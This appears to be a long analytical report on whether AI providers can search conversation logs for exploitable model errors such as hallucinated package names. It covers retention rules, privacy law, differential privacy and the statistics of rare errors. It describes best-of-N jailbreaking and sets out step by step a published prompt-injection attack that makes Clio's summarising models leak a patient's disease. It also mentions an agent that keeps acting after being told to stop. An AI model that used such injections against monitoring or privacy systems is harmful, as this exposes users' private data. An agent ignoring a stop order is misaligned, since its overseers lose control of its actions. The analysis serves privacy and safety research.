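Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that connects it to their own software. OpenAI's *Your data* says the company keeps abuse monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days by default, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm. OpenAI also keeps "application state", the data that some features need to work. This includes records from its hosted agents service, which stay until the customer deletes them. An analyst might find many failed installations in those records, but OpenAI says it stores them to carry out the customer's task.

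Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps nearly all content out of the abuse logs but lets features store application state. Under either option, OpenAI still retains images that may show child sexual abuse. The hosted agents service isn't eligible for zero data retention, so a company that needs zero retention must run its agents through another interface.

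| Traffic | How long the provider keeps it | What stands in the way of a search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer chats, training allowed | Five years (2025 terms) | Privacy law |
| Claude consumer chats, training refused | 30 days (2025 terms) | Privacy law and a short window |
| ChatGPT temporary chats | Up to 30 days (2025 rule) | OpenAI left them out of its simulation study |
| OpenAI's API, default settings | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | The logs exist to enforce OpenAI's rules |
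| Claude Fable and Mythos, business use | At least 30 days by default | Anthropic keeps them to look for misuse |
| Business use with zero data retention | Not kept after processing, with rare exceptions | The provider has almost nothing to search |
| Models on the customer's own machines | Never received | The provider has nothing to search |

### The dispute over 30 days

Until June 2026, businesses could use Anthropic's newest models under zero-retention agreements. On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the requirement overrode existing agreements. Customers had to switch retention on or stay with older models.

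Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Someone who examines each request separately and then discards it will probably miss the pattern.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In its August risk report, Anthropic called its decision to require data logs a danger to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

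On August 19, OpenAI instead published *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which it promised to keep the option and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic had announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Fable 5.1.

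Under the new system, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can keep it in their own cloud accounts, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data*. Willing (2026) fairly describes this change as a retreat, but the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, goes too far.

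The old rule also remains the default. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still required at least 30 days' retention for every Fable and Mythos model, including the 5.2 versions released that month, and still said the new safeguards would roll out in phases. In the meantime, eligible companies can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic therefore has less of these companies' traffic to search than it would have had under its June rule.

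### How the two systems scan conversations

Private Safety Processing analyzes stored conversations, which stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI also said in August that it was developing a version that would store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems read related conversations together to look for signs of danger. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own records and may share the content, for example to appeal.

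Anthropic's design is similar. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that automated systems analyze a "rolling window" of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer, whose own staff review them. Customers can separately choose to store the data in their own cloud, hold the keys themselves, and have the review fully automated. Those who choose their own storage pay their cloud provider for it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

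| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | The customer, or OpenAI in the second version | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, for content on OpenAI's servers | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who reviews a flag | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider learns | The alert's category and severity | Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify |

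Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's June rule. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

In both systems, software that the AI company wrote has to decrypt and read the conversations, even if no employee can. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discusses technologies that could make such software trustworthy. One is confidential computing, in which a processor shields data from the machine's operator while working on it. Another is remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. Tetali counts software updates among the remaining challenges.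 Adding a search for model errors would be such an update, and customers would presumably want to know what it does.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper on its system for September. The paper had appeared by late November, since OpenAI's developer documentation was by then referring customers to one of its appendices. In the documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, without human review unless the law requires it. Where OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

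Under the first arrangement, OpenAI may retain flagged content and also a sample of requests for automated safety review. The sample could be more useful than the flagged content for finding exploitable errors, since it may include ordinary coding requests from people who have done nothing suspicious.

### Could a narrow signal report an unknown error?

Private Safety Processing covers model failures as well as misuse by people. For example, OpenAI wants it to catch an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. But OpenAI had to think of that failure before it could create an alert category for it.

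A broad category, such as "the model recommended a nonexistent package", would avoid part of this problem. The scanner could look up each package name in the public registry and raise an alert when it found nothing. OpenAI might then learn that 300 customers had received an invented name in one month, but not whether they had all received the same name, and an attacker would need a name that recurs.

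To find that out, OpenAI would need the name itself, which is part of the model's answer. Customers would have good reason to refuse, because some names missing from the public registry belong to their private packages. An outsider who learns a private name can publish malware under it on the public registry, and a badly configured build system may download the malware instead of the private package.

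A possible compromise is to send a hash of the name, which is a code computed from the name that doesn't directly reveal it. The same name always gives the same code, so a provider could notice when 50 unrelated companies send the same one. It could then put thousands of coding questions to its own model, hash any invented names in the answers, and look for a match. Many private names would stay hidden because the model would be unlikely to produce them without seeing the customer's files, but anyone could guess an obvious one. Neither company has announced such a feature.

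Counting known errors would be easier. The provider could send customers a list of invented names it had found by probing, and their scanners could return only the number of matches. Something similar might be possible under ordinary zero retention, because classifiers already check each exchange as it happens. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from metadata derived from it, such as classifier outputs, and the exclusion it offers covers the content. OpenAI might therefore keep a classifier's positive result after discarding the answer that triggered it.

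None of this would find kinds of error that nobody had anticipated. To find those, a model on the customer's side would have to describe in words what went wrong, as the log-mining systems do before they group errors. But even a few sentences reveal much more about a conversation than a category and a severity do. The customer could read the description before sending it, but that would make the system more like voluntary bug reporting, and many customers wouldn't bother.

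### What privacy law and contracts allow

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to information about identifiable people, which many conversations contain. Under its purpose limitation rule, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The company also needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't outweigh.

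The argument that log mining is lawful looks fairly strong for consumer chats. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists protecting the security of its services as a purpose for using personal data, and mentions monitoring content as a way to do this. Searching for package names that could lead users to malware fits that purpose reasonably well. The GDPR's preamble also recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

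A regulator could object that slopsquatting endangers users' computers rather than OpenAI's own systems. A more serious objection is that the search may be unnecessary. If a provider could find the same made-up package names by probing its model with artificial prompts, it would be hard to justify reading users' conversations. The legal case for log mining therefore depends partly on whether it finds errors that probing misses.

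Business conversations are harder to keep and search because a provider normally processes a business customer's personal data on that customer's instructions. If the provider searches the data for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records make it awkward for European buyers to approve storage by the provider.

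Contracts may matter more in practice. OpenAI promises not to use API data to "train or improve" its models unless the customer opts in. If OpenAI searched that data for invented package names and then trained its next model to avoid them, it would arguably be improving the model. Searching only to warn customers, or to ask a registry to block a name, seems easier to defend. Unfortunately, this means the provider might be allowed to tell people about an error but not to use what it learned to fix the model.

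Anthropic's wording is looser, since it retains business conversations with its most capable models "to support our safety work", but all its examples concern misuse. By default, no employee can read these conversations, and the few approved reviewers get access only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags something. A program that only counted package names wouldn't need a human reader, so Anthropic could probably run one without changing who has access, but it would be wise to tell customers first.

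### Other people can demand stored logs

In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but in November the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

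A court can therefore override a provider's promise to delete logs after 30 days. This gives even customers who trust the provider a reason to ask for zero retention, and it gives providers a reason to store less. Log mining would also create a dated list of dangerous errors that the company knew about, and someone harmed by one of those errors could ask a court to order its release.

Even if the logs are moved to the customer's cloud, a court may still be able to order their disclosure in a lawsuit against the AI company. Neither company has addressed this possibility.

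### The gap around companies' coding agents

A company's coding agent is probably the most valuable target for slopsquatting, since it often runs on a machine with access to customers' data. Nobody has published error counts for this traffic, so this is an inference from how the attack works.

The same traffic is among the hardest for a provider to search. Companies consider their code valuable and often confidential, and Anthropic offers business customers zero data retention for Claude Code. Cognition and Factory, which make coding agents, welcomed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards because it keeps proprietary data under their or their customers' control.

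Splitting the logs among customers also hides repeated errors. Suppose 500 small firms each receive 50 coding answers a day. At the rate Churilov measured with artificial prompts, a typical name that all five models invented would reach any one firm about once every five months, too rarely for anyone there to see a pattern. The name would appear about 97 times in 30 days across all 500 firms, but no one holds all the logs.

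A large bank that gets 2,000 coding answers a day would see the same name about eight times in 30 days. The new systems ensure that the bank has its own records, and someone who searched them could find the name. But the alerts wouldn't prompt anyone to search, because they concern misuse.

Missing company sessions are less of a problem for discovering errors than for counting them. Anthropic still stores Claude Code sessions from individual subscribers, and a model presumably invents many of the same public package names for a hobbyist as for a bank's engineer. Those sessions are less useful for finding errors that depend on a company's internal tools, and they can't show how many company machines ran a bad install command.

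Even where a provider keeps business traffic, 30 days may be too short. Anthropic could identify January's break-in in August only because it still had the transcript. An outsider may likewise register a hallucinated package name months after a model first produces it. If the package turned out to be malicious, a provider that deletes logs after 30 days could not tell which customers had received the name more than 30 days earlier. It could still keep a list of the hallucinated names after deleting the conversations, and check daily whether anyone had registered one.

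## What do privacy protections hide from the analyst?

Providers that are allowed to search their logs usually still don't let their analysts read them. Instead, software strips out names, replaces each conversation with a short summary, and hides any group that contains too few people. Each of these steps can hide an exploitable error. Most of the evidence comes from public chat records and artificial conversations, but Anthropic tested its own protections on real Claude traffic.

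### Clio's four layers

Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations, has four layers of protection:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, under instructions to leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
2. Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private information.
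4. A model acting as privacy auditor rates each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

Anthropic measured how much private information remained after summarizing and clustering 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained some, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

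The auditor also made these measurements, so the results would leave out anything it missed. It correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private examples were clean descriptions with invented personal details added, which may be easier to spot than a leak made up of several harmless-looking facts.

### The exact name disappears first

The rule against proper nouns removes hallucinated package names, even though they identify nobody. In a summary, the analyst might read that the user wanted to download a machine-learning model and that the suggested install command failed. From 400 such summaries, the analyst can't tell whether the model kept inventing the same name or invented a different one each time. Web domains and placeholder keys disappear in the same way.

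Some distinctive wording survives the privacy protections. Before publishing cluster descriptions in August 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's wording.

Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy breach, but it still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users and make descriptions less distinctive. These changes are sensible for published data, but they would remove the kind of clue that could lead an analyst to a particular package.

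### How a threshold hides a rare error

Suppose the aggregation threshold is 25 accounts and a model makes a certain error in one of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 10 cases. Even if every case came from a different account, only about one such sample in 21,000 would contain 25 or more.

The table shows how the chance grows with the sample. It uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur.

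| Conversations sampled | Expected cases | Chance of at least 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 2 million | 20 | 16% |
| 2.5 million | 25 | 53% |
| 3.4 million | 34 | 95% |

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI publishes usage statistics only for groups of 100 users. With that threshold, the analyst would need 11.7 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

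Clustering can raise the requirement further. If Claude described the error in four different ways and the cases split evenly into four clusters, each cluster would need 25 accounts on its own. The analyst would then need 13.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing any given one of them. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release separately, so a rare error may appear only in a description that also covers unrelated things. Anthropic calls Clio "not useful" for finding rare patterns, even very serious ones.

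Choosing the right conversations can help more than collecting more of them. At the rate Churilov measured with artificial prompts, a typical name that all five models invented would easily pass the threshold in a million coding answers. If a tenth of a million random conversations each contained one coding answer, the name would appear only about 13 times and stay hidden.

### Getting private facts out of the summaries

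Clio's layers are also less secure than Anthropic's measurements suggest. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio with 100 artificial medical chats as targets, which they mixed into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease:

1. The attacker writes a fake chat about a patient with the same details, so that Clio will probably put it in the same cluster as the target's chat.
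2. The fake chat includes instructions that tell Clio's models to keep the details and name the disease in the cluster description.
3. The attacker submits one copy fewer than the minimum cluster size. If the target's chat joins the copies, the cluster is just large enough to be released.
4. The attacker reads the disease in the description.

The threshold helps the attacker here, because the fake cluster appears only if another chat has joined it.

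The paper's headline success rate of up to 65% comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen models. With Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version answered only when it found a matching description. When the attacker knew five symptoms, this version identified the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations and 2% among 100,000, and every answer it gave was correct.

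The privacy auditor performed worst. Across copies of Clio built on four model families, Annamalai and colleagues found 163 descriptions that revealed a disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top privacy rating.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it reveals the sampling period only after a study and the fake chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. This assessment seems right for published research. If Anthropic sampled 1% of its traffic and required 50 conversations per cluster, the attacker would have to submit about 4,900 fake chats to get 49 into the sample. Even then, the target's chat would have only a 1% chance of being sampled.

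Log mining would weaken this defence, because a search for rare errors works best on all the traffic. But the provider could keep the results unpublished so that outsiders couldn't learn from them.

### Differential privacy

Annamalai and colleagues argue that such layers are not enough without a mathematical guarantee. The usual choice is differential privacy, which ensures that published results barely depend on any one person's data. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one person's record, and a randomised procedure M that publishes something about a dataset. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results:

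Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. When ε is 1, a record can make a result at most about 2.7 (e) times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. That allowance matters most when a result would be impossible without one person's record.

Privacy protections can hide a package name that only one user received. Suppose each user contributes one name and the analyst has no list of names in advance. The procedure counts the users for each name, adds random noise to each count, and publishes the names whose noisy count exceeds a threshold T. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, so it exceeds any positive number z with probability ½e^(−εz).

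If several people received a name, removing one of them changes its count by one, and the noise keeps the effect within the limit set by ε. But if only one person received it, the name can't appear in the results without that person's record. The right-hand side of the definition is then e^ε · 0 + δ, so the procedure may publish the name with probability at most δ. The true count is 1, so the noise would have to exceed T − 1:

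½e^(−ε(T−1)) ≤ δ

The smallest threshold that satisfies this is:

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10^-8, ln(50,000,000) is about 17.7, so T is 18.7, or about 19 users. *Differentially Private Set Union* (2020) proves a more general result that reduces to this formula when each user adds one item. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) traces the basic method to 2009 work on publishing search-engine queries.

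A name that 10 users received would pass this threshold only about once in 12,000 attempts. Dividing δ by 100 adds fewer than five users to the threshold. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises it much more, to about 178.

The assumption of one name per user is also restrictive, because a programmer may receive dozens. If each user could contribute ten names, the simplest method would divide ε and δ among the names, which would raise the threshold to about 201. The analyst could instead keep one random name per user, but this would discard much of the data.

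### Why a known list is easier

The threshold is necessary because publishing a name can reveal that somebody received it. If the analyst already has a list of hallucinated names from probing, the names on it reveal nothing about users, so the program can report a noisy count for every name on the list, including those nobody received, without a threshold.

With ε = 1 and one name per user, the noise changes a count by at most 3 about 95% of the time. A name that 10 users received would therefore usually show a count between 7 and 13, whereas the discovery method would almost certainly hide it.

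Noise causes false alarms on a long list. If nobody had received any of the 2,282 names Churilov found, about eight would still show counts above 5, but there would be only about a 5% chance of any count above 10. With a list of ten million guesses, such as small misspellings of real packages, the analyst would have to ignore counts below about 18 to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the list would then have almost no advantage over discovery.

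Researchers have also done more work on private methods that start from a known list of items. *Missing Mass for Differentially Private Domain Discovery* (2026) cites several such methods for finding the most frequent items, but only one earlier method that works without a list. Methods that need a list can't find an item that nobody thought to put on it.

### What a formal guarantee costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied differential privacy to Clio-style summaries. It groups conversations with a noisy form of k-means and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from the top keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

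The team tested Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many topics from ordinary, non-private summaries it preserved:

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No privacy | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee. Cluster sizes and the keyword list each add 1 to ε, bringing the total to 5, so including one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely. At the weakest setting, the total is 17 and a result can become up to about 24 million times as likely.

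AI judges still preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, since both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a judge rated them separately. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania described the conversation as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu, Cohen and colleagues explain that words such as "Russian" may be missing from the keyword list. A hallucinated package name would be left out of the description for the same reason.

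Urania resists the attack on Clio better than Clio does. When the attacker gave an answer, it was right 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25, depending on the models. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%, so a weak guarantee may not protect much.

The differential privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a user with many conversations can affect both the clustering and the statistics for several clusters. A search for package names should therefore count distinct accounts rather than conversations.

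Google's later paper, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), describes using Urania on real requests for generated images. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues at Google (2026) try to recover some of the lost detail. They warn that private discovery can miss categories with few records, so their system has a model propose extra categories from general knowledge, then sorts the conversations into them.

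On factual questions about WildChat, SHIP's results gave the right answer 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for Urania's. The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it for such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. SHIP's approach would still suit log mining. Probing would supply the candidate names, and the logs would show how many users received each one.

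### Extracting only names that can be checked

Finding hallucinated packages doesn't require summaries. A program could search for missing package names where the raw logs are stored, and release only the names and the number of accounts that received each. It would need three privacy measures:

1. It looks names up in a downloaded copy of the public registry's list, so that the lookups don't reveal them to anyone.
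2. It limits how many names each account contributes to the counts.
3. It adds noise and releases only the names that pass the threshold.

By searching the logs for a list of hallucinated names, the analyst would get the exact string an attacker would need, without seeing any conversation. No provider appears to have described such a search. The nearest precedent is Urania's fixed keyword list, which an analyst could replace with the hallucinated names.

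The same method could work for web domains, since a program can check whether a domain is registered. A threshold is still necessary because some domains contain people's names and some missing packages are private to a company. A large company could pass a threshold of 19 accounts by itself, so for private packages the program should count companies instead of accounts.

Passwords are harder because they can't be checked against a registry, and the repeated string is the secret. The program could report how often the most common password recurs without revealing the password.

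Confidential computing can keep the provider's own staff from seeing the raw text. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google already uses that processes conversations this way and applies differential privacy to everything it releases. Outsiders can verify both protections. A search for package names could run on such a system, but an analyst could not open a conversation to check a surprising result.

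### Should anyone read the raw text?

One reason for strict limits is that automatic redaction can work poorly. In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, Claude's summaries of the artificial medical chats still mentioned the disease 49% of the time. The attack also recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 artificial coding chats, although the users had asked for the key to appear unchanged. Coding logs are the best place to look for hallucinated packages, but they are also likely to contain such keys. Users who received a bad install command have done nothing wrong, so reading their conversations is harder to justify than reading a suspected spammer's.

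Anthropic already makes exceptions to Clio's privacy protections when it considers the harm serious enough. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic says employees get no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio to study general patterns. When it uses Clio to look for abuse, however, it turns off the thresholds and the privacy audit, can link results to accounts, and allows a few authorised staff to open individual conversations. A package that steals passwords could do more damage than the spam network Anthropic caught this way. With a threshold of 25 accounts, an analyst couldn't see the pattern until 25 people had received the dangerous command.

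Analysts have little reason to read conversations when looking for errors in package names and domains, because a program can do most of the analysis. They have more reason to do so when an error has no fixed wording, such as when a customer-service agent gives refunds whenever someone makes a certain argument. A summary may leave out the detail that made the argument succeed. A reasonable compromise would be to search summaries first, then let a few authorised people open a small number of the matching conversations and keep a record of who read what.

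## How rare an error can logs reveal?

Even without privacy limits, an analyst can miss an error because too few of the searched conversations contain it. No provider seems to have published how rare an exploitable error can be before its searches would miss it. Analysts can use statistics to answer parts of this question fairly firmly, but researchers have tested the relevant methods mostly on artificial prompts and public coding sessions, not on providers' private logs.

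### What finding nothing proves

Suppose an error occurs in a share r of conversations, and an analyst checks n conversations chosen at random. Each one is free of the error with probability 1 − r, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn) when r is small. If the analyst finds nothing, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which an empty sample would turn up 5% of the time:

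e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean conversations, the error could still occur in three of every million.

An error that occurs in one of every million conversations can still affect many people. If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and each has one conversation a week, the error reaches about 1,200 people a week. A random sample of a million conversations would have a 37% chance of missing it.

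A single case also doesn't show that an error recurs. For an error with a rate of one in a million, the analyst needs these samples:

| Cases the analyst wants to see | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 3.0 million |
| At least 2 | 4.7 million |
| At least 10 | 15.7 million |

OpenAI's threshold of about 0.003% for 700,000 conversations is closer to 20/n than to 3/n, because its audit needed ten cases and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehavior.

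Instead of sampling, the analyst could run a text search for install commands on all 1.2 billion of a week's conversations. Finding nothing would put the upper limit at about three people affected. Having a model read every conversation would cost roughly $590,000 a week at the price Anthropic estimated for Clio in 2024, and much more if many of them were long agent sessions. For a large provider, the cost of reading therefore limits the search more than the size of the log does.

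The rule applies only to the period and kind of traffic sampled. A million clean conversations from August don't rule out an error that starts in September, when a popular package changes its name.

### When false alarms outnumber real cases

The rule of three assumes that the analyst recognises every error, but no grader does. Suppose an error occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and a grader detects 90% of real cases (its recall) but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag about 9 of the 10 real cases, along with about 1,000 conversations without the error. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be real, even though it would classify 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

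*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relationship. If f is the false-alarm rate:

share flagged = r × recall + (1 − r) × f

In the example, the grader flags 0.1009% of conversations, about 100 times the true error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a standard correction, which solves the equation for r:

r = (share flagged − f) / (recall − f)

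This correction works well for common errors but not for rare ones. Suppose f is really 0.1%. If the analyst believes it is 0.09%, the corrected rate is 12 times too high, and if the analyst believes it is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. Even knowing f exactly wouldn't help much, because the number of false alarms varies by about 60 in either direction from one sample to the next, and there are only nine real cases among them.

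The usual remedy is a two-stage review, with a slower, more careful check of only what the first grader flagged. Suppose the second stage keeps 95% of the real cases and rejects 99% of the false alarms. That leaves about 9 real cases and 10 false ones, which a person could read in an hour at three minutes each. At the same rate, reading all the original flags would take about 50 hours, and reading all million conversations would take 50,000 hours.

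Actual results would be worse than these figures if the two stages tend to make the same mistakes, as two models might. For hallucinated packages, a registry lookup is a better second stage than a second model. Repetition also helps, because nine flags that name the same package stand out among a thousand unrelated ones.

The second stage can't recover cases that the first one missed, so somebody also has to check conversations that the grader did not flag. If the analyst checks 1,000 of them and finds no errors, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the rest could still contain errors, or about 3,000 missed cases in the million. Lowering that limit to 30 would take 100,000 checks, also without errors. It takes less work to plant known errors in some conversations and count how many the grader catches, but this measures recall only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

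### Estimating the errors nobody has seen

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of an error that the analyst already has in mind. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the combined rate of error types that have not appeared. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations.

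For example, an analyst checks 10,000 conversations and finds a hallucinated package name in 40 of them. One name appears 12 times, five others appear 9, 6, 3, 2 and 2 times, and six names appear once each. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a name not yet on the list is 6/10,000, or 0.06%, which is about 600 conversations in the next million. The estimated chance that the next hallucinated name will be new is 6/40, or 15%.

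The method works because names seen once are a guide to names that the sample only just missed. A name that occurs with probability p appears exactly once in n conversations with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all names and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)

The average chance that the next conversation contains an unseen name is Σ p(1 − p)^n, which is almost the same and slightly smaller.

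The estimate depends on which errors the analyst counts as the same. If all invented package names count as a single type, that type appears 40 times and the estimate drops to zero. For slopsquatting, each exact name should count as its own type, because an attacker has to register a specific name.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. It treated each path through a program's code as a species and each input as a caught animal. In one test on an image library, the fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours and took 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million.

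The fuzzer's display, however, showed that the last new path had appeared 18 minutes before the first check and only 31 seconds before the second, so a tester might have wrongly thought that discoveries were speeding up. An analyst who judges a log search by how recently it found something new could make the same mistake.

Böhme's estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer would generate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to users instead of a fuzzer, so each defect is weighted by how many people encounter it. This is closer to log mining, and it requires a count of encounters, because a list with one entry per defect would make every defect look as though it had occurred once.

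The estimate exceeds the true value only on average, although the paper's title calls it an upper bound. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 50 user encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of the runs. Anyone using the estimate to decide whether to release a model should add a margin.

A standard margin of error for this estimate is very wide, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that holds for any mix of common and rare types. At 95% confidence, it is about 5 percentage points with 10,000 conversations, which makes the estimate of 0.06% nearly meaningless. With a million, it is still about half a percentage point.

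*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a tighter bound that adapts to the data. The bound remains valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as the result looks good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. The paper tests the bound by sampling repeatedly from about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions in public GitHub repositories, in which a model had identified 538 kinds of failure.

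At the start, about 15% of sessions would have contained a kind of failure not yet seen. When every session was labelled correctly, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, at 95% confidence, that this share was below 10%. Li and colleagues then tried a cheap grader and checked only some of its verdicts, which reduced the number of correct labels needed to 896 but increased the number of sessions to 8,943. This trade-off suits log mining because the sessions already exist and the provider pays only to grade them.

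The checks have to include sessions that the cheap grader passed. Otherwise, if the grader always misses one kind of failure, those failures are never counted and the bound is wrong. The "correct" labels in the experiment also came from a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results show how the statistics behave rather than how many failures the agents really had.

A 10% limit is also far too high for exploitable errors. Lowering it to one in a million would take at least 3 million sessions, even if none of them contained a new failure. The limit also counts a misspelled comment the same as a stolen password. Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can bound the harm from a failure that is extremely rare and extremely severe.

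### Why a rate near zero can hide a dangerous prompt

An error's overall rate combines how often users send each prompt with how the model responds to it. Let q(x) be the share of conversations in which users send prompt x, and let p(x) be the probability that the model then makes the error. The overall rate is:

r = Σ q(x)p(x)

The following invented examples show how little r can reveal about p(x):

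| Prompt | q(x) | p(x) | Expected cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common question | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| A rare wording | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 | 0.05 |
| A wording no ordinary user sends | 0 | 1 in 2 | 0 |

The common question causes 20 times as many errors among users as the rare wording does. But anyone who deliberately sends the rare wording gets the error half the time, and a sample of a million conversations has only about a 5% chance of containing even one case of that error.

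r is a sensible measure of danger for user-triggered errors because the attacker has to wait for victims. Multiplying r by the number of conversations gives the number that contain the error. For attacker-triggered errors, q(x) hardly matters because the attacker chooses the prompt. A prompt that triggers the error half the time is equally useful to an attacker whether ordinary users send it occasionally or never.

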